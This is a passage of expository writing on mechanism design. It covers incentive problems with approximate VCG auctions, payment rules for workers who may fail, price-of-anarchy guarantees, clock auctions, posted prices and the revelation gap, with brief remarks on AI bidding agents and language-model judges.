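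Private signals can also make new outcomes possible. In the second example, both platforms get 10 if they coordinate their actions correctly and lose money if they do not. The right combination depends on demand, which only Bob knows. Platform 2 privately sends Ann and Bob each a signal of 1 or 2. It takes action X if the signals match and action Y if they differ. The chance of a match is two thirds whichever signal a participant receives, so neither participant's own signal reveals anything about platform 2's action. Platform 1 asks both participants for their signals and Bob for the level of demand, and can then coordinate perfectly with platform 2.

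When demand is low, Bob expects 4.5 whether he reports it honestly or claims that it is high, so he is willing to be honest. If he knew that platform 2 had chosen X, he would get 3 by being honest and 5 by lying. The participants must therefore pass on information about platform 2's action without understanding it. Attar and colleagues prove that without private signals, no mechanism can earn the platforms 10 each in equilibrium, however rich its messages. The signals substitute for direct communication between the platforms, which could also achieve this outcome.

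Attar and colleagues suggest that auctioneers may gain by revealing their reserve price to only some bidders, and that manufacturers could use private signals to collude through the retailers they share. They also give a new revelation principle for markets with at least two platforms and two participants. Under it, each platform asks participants for their types and for the private signals they have received from other platforms, and further rounds of communication don't make any new outcomes possible.

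### Agents that carry terms between platforms

Neither Peters nor Attar and colleagues model AI agents, so applying their results to such agents is an inference. One implication is that a platform should not assume an agent's report of its user's value or cost is complete. For example, a translator whose agent wins a job on one platform may have less time for a job on another, which raises the translator's cost of doing it. Each platform could ask the agent what work the translator has accepted elsewhere, as in Pavan and Calzolari's approach, without asking how the other platform works.

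Agents may also make high prices easier to sustain. An agent that collects quotes from 20 platforms can pass them on at almost no cost, far below the 37% limit in Peters's model. Each user may get a better price if their agent relays a lower quote. But if every agent does this and platforms respond as in the pricing example, no platform can win customers by cutting its price. The three buyers in that example would pay nothing if they could all commit never to tell one seller about the other's terms. Relaying quotes does not always raise prices, because platforms may ignore the messages or compete harder.

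Agents could also carry signals that they cannot decode. A quote number or discount code could be half of a message, which another platform decodes by combining it with the half from another user's agent. An agent could guard against this by passing on only prices and terms that its user can read. If one company's software acted for both users and pooled their data, it could decode the message itself. In Attar and colleagues' second example, that would give Bob a reason to lie.

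## What breaks when the platform can only compute or execute approximately?

The VCG mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy only if the platform finds the allocation with the greatest total reported value. When bidders want bundles of items, no known method finds that allocation quickly in all large cases, so a real platform may have to use a faster method that usually gets close. Using that method can change the allocation and give bidders a reason to misreport their values.

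Suppose two items, a and b, are for sale. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10, bidder 2 values a at 9, and bidder 3 values b at 9. A greedy rule goes through the bids from highest to lowest and grants each one that doesn't conflict with a bid it has already granted. It gives both items to bidder 1 for a total value of 10, although selling them to bidders 2 and 3 would yield 18. Now suppose bidder 2 claims to value a at 11. The rule grants this bid, rejects bidder 1's, and gives b to bidder 3. The VCG formula charges bidder 2 the loss to the others, who would get 10 without bidder 2 and now get 9. Bidder 2 pays 1 for an item it values at 9, and so gains 8 by lying.

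It has also raised the total value by 8. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show why the two amounts match. If the platform chooses allocation $x$, the VCG formula gives participant $i$ a payoff of

$$v_i(x)+\sum_{j\ne i}\hat v_j(x)-H_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the participant's true value, $\hat v_j$ are the values the others report, and $H_i$ depends only on those reports. Each participant therefore wants the total to be as large as possible. An exact optimiser achieves this when the participant is honest. With a shortcut, the participant may be able to steer the platform to a better allocation by lying.

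Such lies are risky because a bidder has to guess what the others will bid. If bidder 1's bid were 20, bidder 2 could win by claiming 21, but would pay 11 for an item worth 9. Honesty is risky too. When everyone is honest in the original example, the formula charges bidder 1 the 18 that the others would have got, for a pair worth 10. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* (Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham) gives a similar example in which an honest winner pays 11 for an item worth 10.

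### Charging the lowest winning bid

Lehmann and colleagues keep the greedy rule and change the payments. They assume that each bidder wants one particular bundle and that the rule is monotone, meaning that a winning bid still wins if the bidder offers more money or asks for fewer items. The other bids then set a threshold that each bidder must exceed to win. Winners pay their threshold and losers pay nothing. As in a second-price auction, bidders cannot change the price they face, so bidding honestly is a dominant strategy.

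In the example, bidder 1 wins and pays 9. If bidder 2 claims 11, bidder 2 wins but pays 10, for a loss of 1, so the lie no longer works. The total value is still only 10, though. The platform can do better by ranking each bid divided by the square root of the number of items in the bundle. Bidder 1's score is then $10/\sqrt2$, or about 7.1, so bidders 2 and 3 win with scores of 9. Neither pays anything, because the other's bid would still have blocked bidder 1 and even a bid near zero would have won. Exact VCG would have charged them 1 each.

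With $k$ items, the square-root ranking always achieves at least $1/\sqrt k$ of the greatest possible total. Lehmann and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can guarantee substantially more, unless a widely held conjecture about computational difficulty is false. For 100 items the guarantee is only 10%, though they report experiments in which the rule did much better on average.

Honesty stops being a dominant strategy when a bidder is interested in several bundles. In another example from the same paper, the auction ranks bids by average price per item. Red wants a at 12. Green values a at 10, b at 10 and the pair at 30. If Green is honest, it wins the pair and pays 24, twice Red's bid, for a gain of 6. If Green claims that the pair is worth only 23, its average of 11.5 falls below Red's bid. Red then gets a, and Green gets b for nothing, for a gain of 10.

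No other payment rule can fix this. Suppose Red bids 10 for a, and Green wants either b or the pair. The greedy rule gives Green the pair if Green reports a value above 20 for it, and otherwise only b. The prices of b and the pair cannot depend on Green's reports, or Green would choose the report that made them lowest. If Green values the pair at just over 20 and b at just under 10, Green will report honestly only if the pair costs at most about 10 more than b. But if Green values the pair at just under 20 and b at nothing, Green will report honestly only if the pair costs at least about 20 more than b, so no prices work in both cases.

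Lehmann and colleagues also consider a player who uses several agents, each bidding for one bundle. An agent that cares only about its own bundle will bid honestly, but the player may gain by coordinating the agents so that one loses to benefit another. A platform that relies on this payment rule therefore needs to know which agents work for the same user.

### Optimising exactly over fewer outcomes

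Another repair keeps the VCG formula but restricts the platform to a limited list of allocations. If the platform fixes this list in advance and always finds the best allocation on it, the mechanism is VCG with fewer possible outcomes, and honest bidding is again a dominant strategy. For example, the platform could sell everything as a single package. Bidder 1 would then win the pair and pay 9. If bidder 2 claimed 11, it would win the pair and pay 10, for a loss of 1.

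| Rule | Winners when all are honest | Revenue | Total value | Bidder 2's gain from claiming 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact VCG | 2 and 3 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Greedy by bid, VCG formula | 1 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Greedy by bid, lowest winning bid | 1 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Greedy by bid over square root of size, lowest winning bid | 2 and 3 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Pair sold only as a package, VCG formula | 1 | 9 | 10 | −1 |

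Nisan and Ronen prove that this is essentially the only way to keep the VCG formula truthful in an auction of bundles. Any such mechanism that falls short of the optimum is also not "reasonable" in their sense, because it sometimes denies a bidder an item that nobody else wants. Suppose each bidder wants exactly what an allocation missing from the list would give them. Their wishes don't conflict, but the platform cannot satisfy them all. For example, if bidder 1 dropped out of the package sale, either bidder 2 or bidder 3 would get both items and the other would get nothing.

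The problem is worse when the platform is buying. Nisan and Ronen show that in many problems where the platform must minimise total cost, such as finding the cheapest route through a network of privately owned links, a truthful VCG-based mechanism is either optimal or sometimes arbitrarily far from optimal. They did not settle whether their auction results still hold when values have an upper limit or the algorithm uses randomness. Restricted lists can work well in special cases. *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2009) describes one such case, the sale of many identical items, where a restricted list guarantees half the best total. A randomised version gets as close to the best total as the platform likes.

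Nisan and Ronen also propose a "second chance" mechanism that lets bidders help the algorithm without lying. Along with their values, bidders may submit an appeal, which suggests other inputs to try. Bidder 2 could report 9 truthfully and ask the platform to try 11 instead. The platform would find the allocation to bidders 2 and 3, calculate that it is worth 18 at the reported values, and adopt it. A bidder who knows of a profitable lie can submit it as an appeal instead, and the platform will act on it only if it increases the allocation's total value at the reported values. This removes the reason to tell any lie the bidder can think of, but it does not make honesty a dominant strategy, since a bidder might overlook a good appeal.

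### Repairing incentives with samples of types

The platform can also start from any algorithm and repair the incentives afterwards, if it knows how the bidders' types are distributed. The resulting mechanism is only Bayesian incentive-compatible, so honesty is no longer a dominant strategy.

Hartline and Lucier (2009), in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, consider bidders who each have a single value for being served. Let $x(v)$ be the chance that the algorithm serves a bidder who reports $v$, averaged over the other bidders' values. Payments that make honesty optimal exist exactly when $x(v)$ never falls as $v$ rises, and on average they must then equal

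$$p(v)=v\,x(v)-\int_0^v x(z)\,dz,$$

if a bidder with value 0 pays nothing. Approximation algorithms often violate this condition. Suppose a bidder's value is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the algorithm serves these values with probability 20%, 80% and 40%. A bidder with value 3 then has a better chance by claiming 2.

Hartline and Lucier fix this by randomly redrawing some bids. When the bidder reports 2 or 3, the platform picks one of the two at random and gives it to the algorithm. Both types now have a 60% chance of being served, so a higher bid no longer lowers the bidder's chance. The bidder's average value from being served rises from 1 to about 1.07, because the bidder is served less often at value 2 and more often at value 3. The other bidders' chances don't change, because the algorithm still receives 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The platform can therefore fix each bidder's incentives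 separately.

In practice, the platform has to estimate these probabilities by running the algorithm on sample bids. Estimation errors can let bidders gain slightly by lying. Hartline and Lucier remove these gains by occasionally using a simpler rule under which a higher bid clearly improves the bidder's chances. For $n$ bidders with values between 0 and 1, they can keep the loss of total value below any chosen $\varepsilon$. The running time of the almost truthful version grows roughly as $n^3/\varepsilon^3$, so halving the permitted loss makes it take about eight times as long.

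Calculating payments takes up to $2n$ further runs on average. The payments are also correct only on average, so a winner may pay their whole bid, pay nothing or receive money. The method preserves total value but can fail to preserve other goals, such as finishing a set of jobs as early as possible.

*The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (2019) traces how later work extended the method to bidders with different values for different outcomes, at first only with approximate truthfulness. Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues (2017), in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, made it exact. For each bidder, the mechanism works roughly as follows:

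1. The platform hides the bidder's reported type among imaginary types drawn from the same distribution.
2. It draws a second set of types as stand-ins.
3. It matches the first set to the second, favouring matches in which a type would like the outcome that its stand-in produces.
4. It runs the original algorithm on the stand-in matched to the real bidder.

The platform can only estimate how much a bidder of a given type would value a stand-in's outcome, because that outcome also depends on the other bidders. Dughmi and colleagues avoid estimating this value by using samples directly to make random choices. Suppose two options have unknown average values of 0.6 and 0.3, and each sample is either 1 or 0. The platform picks an option at random, takes one sample from it, chooses that option if the sample is 1, and otherwise starts again. It chooses the first option exactly two thirds of the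 time without learning either average. A refined version favours the better options more strongly, and its lottery exactly maximises the bidder's expected value minus a known penalty, so suitable payments make honesty optimal.

With $m$ stand-ins, the number of samples for each match grows roughly as $m^2/\delta^4$, where a smaller $\delta$ makes the lottery favour the best option more strongly. The number of stand-ins depends on how many types it takes to represent the range of possible preferences. If a type consists of ten numbers and each can take ten levels, there are ten billion combinations. The method is therefore practical only if preferences have a simple structure.

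Both reductions also require bidders to trust the platform's random draws. A bidder who loses after the platform has replaced their bid cannot tell whether the platform rigged the draw, unless it committed to its random numbers in advance.

### Leaving hard computation to the participants

All these repairs aim for honest reports, which leaves the platform with the hard computation. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, question that aim. Conitzer (2006), in *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, describes a case where a mechanism that invites lies is easier to run and sometimes gives a better result.

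The example concerns a graph, but we can restate it as a platform choosing a team of a given size from a long list of firms, some pairs of which conflict. Finding a team without conflicts is NP-hard. A client reports either a favourite team or no favourite. A client with a favourite wants it so much that the platform should always grant it. A client with no favourite gains 1 from any conflict-free team and nothing from other teams. A second party, which reports nothing, gains 2 if the team contains a conflict.

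If the client has no favourite, a team with a conflict gives a total of 2, compared with 1 for a conflict-free team. But if the platform chose a team with a conflict, the client could falsely name a conflict-free team as its favourite. The best truthful mechanism must therefore search for a conflict-free team and choose it if one exists. Conitzer's alternative skips the search and gives a client who reports no favourite some team with a conflict. A client who can find a conflict-free team will lie and get it, so the total is the same as under the truthful mechanism. A client who cannot find one will accept the team with a conflict, and the total is higher.

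This is consistent with the revelation principle, which assumes unlimited computation. A truthful mechanism could imitate the alternative only if the platform did the client's search itself. The example allows neither payments nor randomisation, and Conitzer leaves open whether the result holds when they are allowed. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case, so a client's agent may often find the lie quickly. The platform can expect less extra value as agents get better at searching, but the alternative never does worse than the best truthful mechanism, and the platform avoids doing the search.

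Communication can also rule out honest reporting as an equilibrium, if a participant loses more than it gains by sending its full type. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gives an extreme example in which a player gets a payoff of 1 for doing nothing and 0 for making any effort. Doing nothing is an equilibrium there, but no mediator can make truthful reporting one.

Limits on communication also restrict what a truthful mechanism can guarantee. Suppose bidders can have any values for bundles of $m$ items, and the amount of information they send must not grow exponentially with $m$. Then no deterministic auction with dominant strategies can guarantee much more than $1/m$ of the highest possible total value, and selling all the items as one package already guarantees $1/m$. A randomised auction can guarantee a share on the order of $1/\sqrt m$.

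### Workers who may not finish

A perfectly computed allocation can still go wrong if the chosen worker fails to do the job. In *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013) study workers who privately know their costs and chances of success. In their example, a completed task is worth 210 to the buyer. A worker bears the cost of an attempt even if it fails.

| Worker | Cost | Chance of success | Expected total value |
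|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| B | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| C | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Standard VCG fails here because a worker's type affects the outcome as well as how much the worker values it. If A claims to be certain of success, A appears to offer 180 and wins. The VCG formula then pays A 210 − 129 = 81, which leaves A with a gain of 51 after costs. The expected total falls from 129 to 75.

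Porter and colleagues make the payment depend on whether the worker succeeds. Let $V$ be the value of the task and $W_{-i}$ the best expected total without worker $i$. The winner receives $V-W_{-i}$ after a success and pays $W_{-i}$ after a failure. If everyone is honest, C wins, receives 100 for succeeding or pays 110 for failing, and expects a gain of

$$0.9\times100-0.1\times110-60=19.$$

If A won by claiming certainty, A would get 81 half the time and pay 129 the other half. After the cost of 30, A would expect to lose 54. Honesty is now a dominant strategy. A worker also wouldn't profit from accepting the job and then deliberately skipping it, though the model leaves out workers who fail out of malice.

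The buyer ends up with 110 whether or not C succeeds, so C bears all the risk. One time in ten, C loses 170, including the cost of the attempt. *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty* (2015) proves, in a more general setting, that such payments are truthful if and only if participants are risk-neutral about execution. A freelancer who cannot afford to lose 170 may not be risk-neutral. The platform would also need a deposit to collect the fine. According to Porter and colleagues, the platform could scale the payments down if it could verify costs after the work.

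The mechanism also assumes that workers know their own chances of success, but AI agents may not. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) extends the approach to cases where other participants have experience of a worker's reliability.

Porter and colleagues' mechanism handles several tasks if the buyer's values for them add up, but the buyer can lose money if the tasks are worth something only together. Suppose a buyer values a translated and typeset contract at 100 but has no use for either step alone, and only one worker can do each. If both workers are sure to succeed at no cost, each adds 100 to the total and receives 100, so the buyer pays 200. Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism can, in general, avoid such losses while keeping honesty a dominant strategy, participation voluntary and the allocation efficient.

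The same impossibility holds when one task can't start until another finishes. An alternative is to base each worker's payment on which tasks all the workers actually completed. Honesty is then a best choice for each worker only if the others are honest, since a translator who overstates their own reliability can cost the typesetter money.

### Language models as judges and as market-clearers

To pay by results, the platform must know whether the work succeeded. For a translation, it might use a language model to check the work. Suppose the model always passes good work but also passes failed work with probability $f$. Under Porter and colleagues' payment rule, workers now do best to report their chance of passing the check, and the platform chooses between them using those reports. A appears to offer $75+105f$ and C appears to offer $129+21f$. If the model misses more than about 64% of failures,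 the platform chooses A, although half of A's work is bad. With a lower miss rate, it still chooses C, but the buyer sometimes pays C for work that failed. The threshold depends on the workers' costs and reliability, so a platform would have to measure the model's error rate on the kind of work it sells, and allow for workers who learn to tailor their work to the model.

A language model that chooses the allocation is another approximate algorithm. Combining it with the VCG formula would reward bidders for steering it. Charging each winner the lowest bid that would still have won requires the model's choices to be monotone, which would be hard to prove. Hartline and Lucier's method would still apply to bidders with a single value, because it treats the algorithm as a black box, but the platform would have to run the model many times. The platform could use less computation by having the model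 list possible allocations before it sees any bids, then having ordinary software find the best one on the list and calculate VCG payments. A poor list would lower the total value but would not give bidders a reason to lie.

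## Which mechanisms keep their guarantees without truthful reports?

A first-price auction gives bidders a reason to bid less than their values, so its results depend on how they judge their rivals. An analyst can still give a guarantee by working out how bad the worst equilibrium could be. The usual measure is the price of anarchy, the worst-case ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare reached in equilibrium. Welfare is the total value that winners place on what they get, before subtracting payments. If the price of anarchy is 2, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible welfare.

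### Bidding half one's value

If bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution, the bidder with the highest value wins a first-price auction in equilibrium, but a bidder with a lower value may win if the distributions differ. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) discusses an example from Vickrey in which the first bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the second's is uniform between 0 and 2. The first bidder faces tougher competition and therefore bids closer to its value. With a value of 0.9, it bids 0.55 and beats a rival with a value of 1.3, who bids 0.52.

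Most auctions with unequal bidders have no equilibrium that anyone can write down as a formula. Roughgarden and colleagues avoid the need for one by considering a single alternative open to every bidder, which is to bid half their value. Let $p$ be the highest bid in the equilibrium, and suppose a bidder with value $v$ switches to $v/2$:

- If $v/2$ wins, the bidder gains $v/2$, which is at least $v/2-p$.
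- If $v/2$ loses, the bidder gains 0. Someone else must have bid at least $v/2$, so $v/2-p$ is at most 0.

Either way, the bidder gains at least $v/2-p$ and never loses money. In equilibrium no bidder can gain by switching, so everyone already expects at least this much. Now count $v/2-p$ for whoever has the highest value and 0 for everyone else. (Bidders don't need to know who has the highest value, because the alternative bid depends only on their own.) Adding up and averaging over all possible values gives

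$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i u_i\Big]\ge \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i v_i\big]-\mathbb{E}[p].$$

The seller receives $p$, so adding the seller's revenue to the bidders' gains shows that welfare is at least half the optimum. This holds for any number of bidders, even if their values are correlated.

*Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) raises the guarantee to $1-1/e$, or about 63%, by replacing the bid of $v/2$ with a carefully chosen random bid. For independent values, *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) shows that the exact figure is $1-1/e^2$, or about 86.5%. In the worst case, one bidder with a fixed high value faces many bidders with lower values. Each lower-value bidder has a negligible chance of winning, but together they win often enough to cause the loss.

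By this measure, the first-price auction does better than the truthful second-price auction. Suppose that in a second-price auction a bidder with value 1 bids 10 and a bidder with value 5 bids 0. These bids are an equilibrium, because the first bidder wins for free and the second would have to pay 10 to win. The outcome achieves a fifth of the possible welfare, and with other numbers the share can be arbitrarily small. Syrgkanis and Tardos give a guarantee for the second-price auction only under the assumption that nobody bids above their value.

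### Several auctions at once

A set of truthful auctions may not be truthful as a whole. A buyer who needs one server and finds two platforms selling one each by second-price auction cannot safely bid the full value on both, because the buyer might win twice. The halving argument copes better with this. Syrgkanis and Tardos call a mechanism $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for any values, each participant has an alternative action $a_i^*$, possibly random, such that whatever actions $a$ the participants are taking,

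$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}[u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})]\ge \lambda\,\mathrm{OPT}-\mu\,R(a),$$

where OPT is the best possible welfare and $R(a)$ is the revenue. Every equilibrium then achieves at least $\lambda/\max(1,\mu)$ of the best welfare. The proof above is the case with $\lambda=1/2$ and $\mu=1$.

If several smooth mechanisms run at the same time, the combination is smooth with the same $\lambda$ and $\mu$, provided that participants don't treat items from different mechanisms as complements. First-price auctions on separate platforms therefore keep the 63% guarantee even if the platforms don't coordinate.

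The guarantee is much weaker if some bidders want items only as a set. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example with 100 items. A hundred small bidders each want a different item and value it at 1, and two large bidders each want all 100 items and value the whole set at 1. The platform accepts the combination of bids with the highest total, and winners pay what they bid. If the large bidders both bid 1 and the small ones bid 0, nobody can gain by changing their bid alone, since a small bidder would have to bid at least 1 to win an item worth 1. Welfare is then 1 out of a possible 100.

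The greedy rule of Lehmann and colleagues, which divides each bid by the square root of the number of items, removes this equilibrium. The large bids score 0.1, so a small bidder can win by bidding 0.11. When winners pay their bids, this rule guarantees about 6% of the best welfare for 100 items, while exact optimisation guarantees at most 1%. Exact optimisation has the lower guarantee, even though it is the better algorithm, because it requires a lone small bidder to outbid the whole package.

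### Bidders that learn

Bidding software often adjusts its bids from experience and may never reach an equilibrium. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average payoff over time approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. If its user's value stays the same, always bidding half that value is a fixed action. The learner therefore does at least as well on average as it would have by halving, which is all the proof needs. Roughgarden and colleagues show that every guarantee based on smoothness extends to no-regret learners in this way, including the 63% bound.

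Jin and Lu's 86.5% does not carry over, because their proof relies on more of the conditions for equilibrium. In *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016) studied the patterns of bids that no-regret learners can settle into when values are fixed. They proved that the worst case for such patterns, which earlier work had shown to be exactly 63%, rises to 81% if nobody bids above their value.

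The seller has less protection. In one example, the bidders have values of 1 and 2, and their bids rise and fall together. Both bid about 1 in 63% of rounds and less in the others, so the average price is about 0.91, although any Nash equilibrium would give the seller at least 1. The bidder with value 2 could win every round by bidding 1, gaining 1 each time, but already gains 1.016 on average and so has no regret. In the worst case, revenue falls to 26% of the second-highest value.

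Such patterns are possible but not inevitable. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) studies two learners that favour whatever bids have done best on average so far. If their behaviour settles into a single pattern, the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and pays, on average, about the other bidder's value. All these results assume that users give the software their true values, although a user may have reasons to give it a different one.

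### Clock auctions and obvious strategies

In an ascending auction, also called a clock auction, a bidder only has to stay in until the price reaches their value. Bidding one's value in a sealed second-price auction is equivalent in theory, but people in laboratory experiments make more mistakes with sealed bids. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) gives a definition that separates the two formats. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the earliest point where any other strategy departs from it, the best possible outcome of departing is no better than the worst possible outcome of continuing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy.

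Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder and the clock stands at $8. Quitting now earns at most $0 and staying in until $10 earns at least $0, so staying in is obviously right. In the sealed auction, a bid of $11 might win at $3, for a gain of $7, while a bid of $10 might lose and earn nothing. The best outcome of the wrong bid is therefore better than the worst outcome of the right one. To see that $10 is still the better bid, the bidder must reason case by case that whenever $11 wins at $3, $10 would too.

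The revelation principle does not preserve obviously dominant strategies. Bidders have one in a clock auction but lose it in the direct version, which is the sealed second-price auction. A designer who wants obviously dominant strategies therefore has to consider mechanisms that unfold over time.

Li compared three pairs of mechanisms in the laboratory. In theory, both mechanisms in a pair produce the same outcomes, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. Subjects played the dominant strategy significantly more often under that mechanism, even after five rounds with feedback. Bidders in a clock auction, one of the obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, also see the price rise and can learn when rivals quit, so the comparison does not prove that obviousness alone made the difference.

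A programmer can write the dominant strategy into bidding software, so the case for clock auctions is weaker when the bidders are programs. Whether language models that read the rules for themselves need the extra help is a question for experiments. But software doesn't stop a platform from breaking its word where participants can't detect it, and Li proves that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, such as clock auctions, also help with this problem. Suppose a platform talks to each participant privately and can commit to a participant only on points where that participant might catch it breaking its word. It can then give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, and whatever the platform does within those limits, if and only if an obviously strategy-proof mechanism exists for the outcome it wants. Akbarpour and Li showed that the clock auction with the best reserve is also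 credible.

Few mechanisms are obviously strategy-proof. Li shows that when each participant is either in or out of the allocation, as in an auction where everyone wants one unit, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a clock auction, though each participant may face a different price. Top trading cycles, a standard method of swapping goods without money, has no obviously strategy-proof version with three or more participants. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) describes the clock auction as a full solution for selling a single item and investigates how much welfare obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can achieve with several items.

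### Posted prices

A posted price is simpler still, because the buyer only has to compare the price with their value. Suppose buyers with independent values arrive one at a time, and the platform sells an item to the first who accepts a fixed price. If that price is half the expected highest value, the prophet inequality guarantees that expected welfare is at least half of what a platform that knew every value in advance could achieve.

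The University of Pennsylvania's *Posted Pricings and Prophet Inequalities* proves it by splitting welfare into revenue and buyers' gains. Let $V$ be the highest value, $t=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[V]$ the price and $q$ the chance that the item sells. Expected revenue is $qt$. Each buyer finds the item still available with probability at least $1-q$, whatever their own value, so the buyers together expect to gain at least

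$$(1-q)\sum_i\mathbb{E}[\max(v_i-t,0)]\ge(1-q)(\mathbb{E}[V]-t)=(1-q)t.$$

Revenue and gains therefore add up to at least $t$, which is half the expected highest value.

The price balances two risks. If it is too low, an early buyer with a low value takes the item, and if it is too high, the item goes unsold. With two buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the price is 1/3, and expected welfare is 16/27, or 89% of the optimum. *Prophet Inequalities* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example that no rule can guarantee more than half of the optimum in every case. The first buyer's value is certainly 1, and the second's is 100 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. Selling to the first buyer yields 1, and waiting for the second also yields 1 on average. A platform that knew both values in advance would average 1.99, almost twice as much.

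The welfare guarantee holds whatever order buyers arrive in, and the platform needs to know only the expected highest value. Brown University's *prophet inequality* describes a version for revenue that sets a separate price for each buyer using virtual values and earns at least half as much as Myerson's optimal auction. *Prophet Inequalities Made Easy* (2016) extends the welfare guarantee to sales of several items.

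Posted prices sacrifice price discovery, a drawback that *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (2016) identifies. The platform has to set the price from what it already knows, whereas an auction uses the bids to find the right price. The guarantee also assumes that each buyer comes only once. If buyers can return and the platform cannot commit to its price, they may refuse the price in the hope of a discount, like the buyer in the rental example.

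### Menus and the taxation principle

A posted price is a menu with two options: the item at that price, or no item and no payment. According to the taxation principle, every dominant-strategy incentive-compatible mechanism amounts to a menu for each participant, which may depend on the others' reports but not on the participant's own. If two reports led to the same allocation at different prices, a participant whose true type led to the higher price would send the other report. In a truthful mechanism, each allocation must therefore have a single price, and the participant must get the option they like best.

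The name comes from taxation. A government can't observe how much people are able to earn, so it sets a tax for each level of income and lets them choose how much to earn. In a second-price auction, the menu offers the item at a price equal to the highest rival bid. In the VCG example with bidders A, B and C, B's menu offers the first item for 4.

The menu gives the same result as the direct mechanism, but the platform learns less about the firm. Suppose a translation costs 100 by Friday or 60 by Monday. A firm that would pay 150 extra for Friday and one that would pay 500 extra both choose Friday, and the platform cannot tell them apart. This leaves the platform with less information to exploit later, though the choice still reveals something. The firm's agent also doesn't have to put a number on every possible deadline.

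A platform that uses menus still needs information about the other participants. It cannot price B's item at 4 until it knows what A and C would pay. It could instead post prices based on past data, but those prices might be wrong.

### The revelation gap

Myerson's reserve and the posted price above require the platform to know something about the distribution of values. If it does not, a first-price auction has an advantage over its direct version, because bidders adjust their own bids when the distribution changes and the rules stay the same. The direct version has to adjust bids for them, as the halving rule did, and the platform cannot do this without knowing the distribution.

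Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)*, introduced the revelation gap to measure this disadvantage. For a mechanism $M$, let $M(F)$ be its expected performance when values have distribution $F$, and let $\mathrm{SB}(F)$ be the performance of the best mechanism designed for $F$. The guarantee of a class of mechanisms is

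$$\rho=\sup_M\inf_F\frac{M(F)}{\mathrm{SB}(F)}.$$

In Hartline's later version, the gap is $1-\rho_{\text{truthful}}/\rho_{\text{all}}$, the share of the guarantee lost by insisting on truthful reports of types.

| Setting | Best guarantee with truthful mechanisms | Guarantee of a known non-truthful mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, bidders with equal budgets | 36.8% to 98.7% (ratios of $e$ to 1.013) | 100% (all-pay auction) |
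| Revenue, one buyer and one past value, regular distributions | at most 51.1% (1.957) | 54.5% (1.835) |
| The same, with a rising hazard rate | at most 64.8% (1.543) | 77.2% (1.296) |
| Gains from trade, one buyer and one seller | 0 | 50% (random proposer) |

In the first row, all bidders have the same known spending limit, and their values come from the same distribution, which must satisfy a regularity condition. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. Bidders with the highest values all bid the limit and tie, and these are the same ties that the best mechanism for that distribution would create. Feng and Hartline prove that no truthful mechanism can match the all-pay auction for every distribution, though the loss they prove is only a little over 1%.

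The next two rows come from *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2021). A seller knows one past value from the buyer's distribution, and the buyer knows the distribution but not the past value. Hartline describes a simple version of the mechanism for distributions with a rising hazard rate, a stricter condition than regularity that makes very high values rarer. In this version, the buyer decides whether to accept a price of 0.824 times the hidden past value. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the price averages 0.412, so buyers with values above 0.412 accept. Revenue is about 0.242, close to the 0.25 that a seller who knew the distribution would earn. Posting the past value itself as the price earns only 0.167. If values were uniform between 0 and 100 instead, buyers would raise their threshold to 41.2 under the same rules.

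A buyer with a value of 0.5 should accept, but takes the risk that the past value was 0.9, in which case the buyer will pay 0.74. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the seller earns more by taking advantage of what the buyer knows. They also prove that no mechanism can guarantee more than about 93% in this setting.

### Trade between one buyer and one seller

The gap is total in the last row of the table. Suppose a platform connects a buyer and a seller, knows nothing about their values and costs, and cannot subsidise trades. If honesty must be best for every distribution of values and costs, it must be best even when each side is certain of the other's value or cost. Honesty therefore has to be a dominant strategy.

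Suppose such a mechanism completed every worthwhile trade with probability at least $\rho$. Consider a buyer with value $v$ and a seller with cost $c$ who trade with probability exactly $\rho$. The buyer could claim a value just above $c$ and still trade with probability at least $\rho$, paying almost nothing above $c$. The buyer must therefore gain at least about $\rho(v-c)$ from reporting honestly. By the same argument, the seller must gain at least about $\rho(v-c)$. But the trade creates only $\rho(v-c)$ in total, so the platform would have to pay the difference if $\rho$ were positive, and $\rho$ must therefore be zero.

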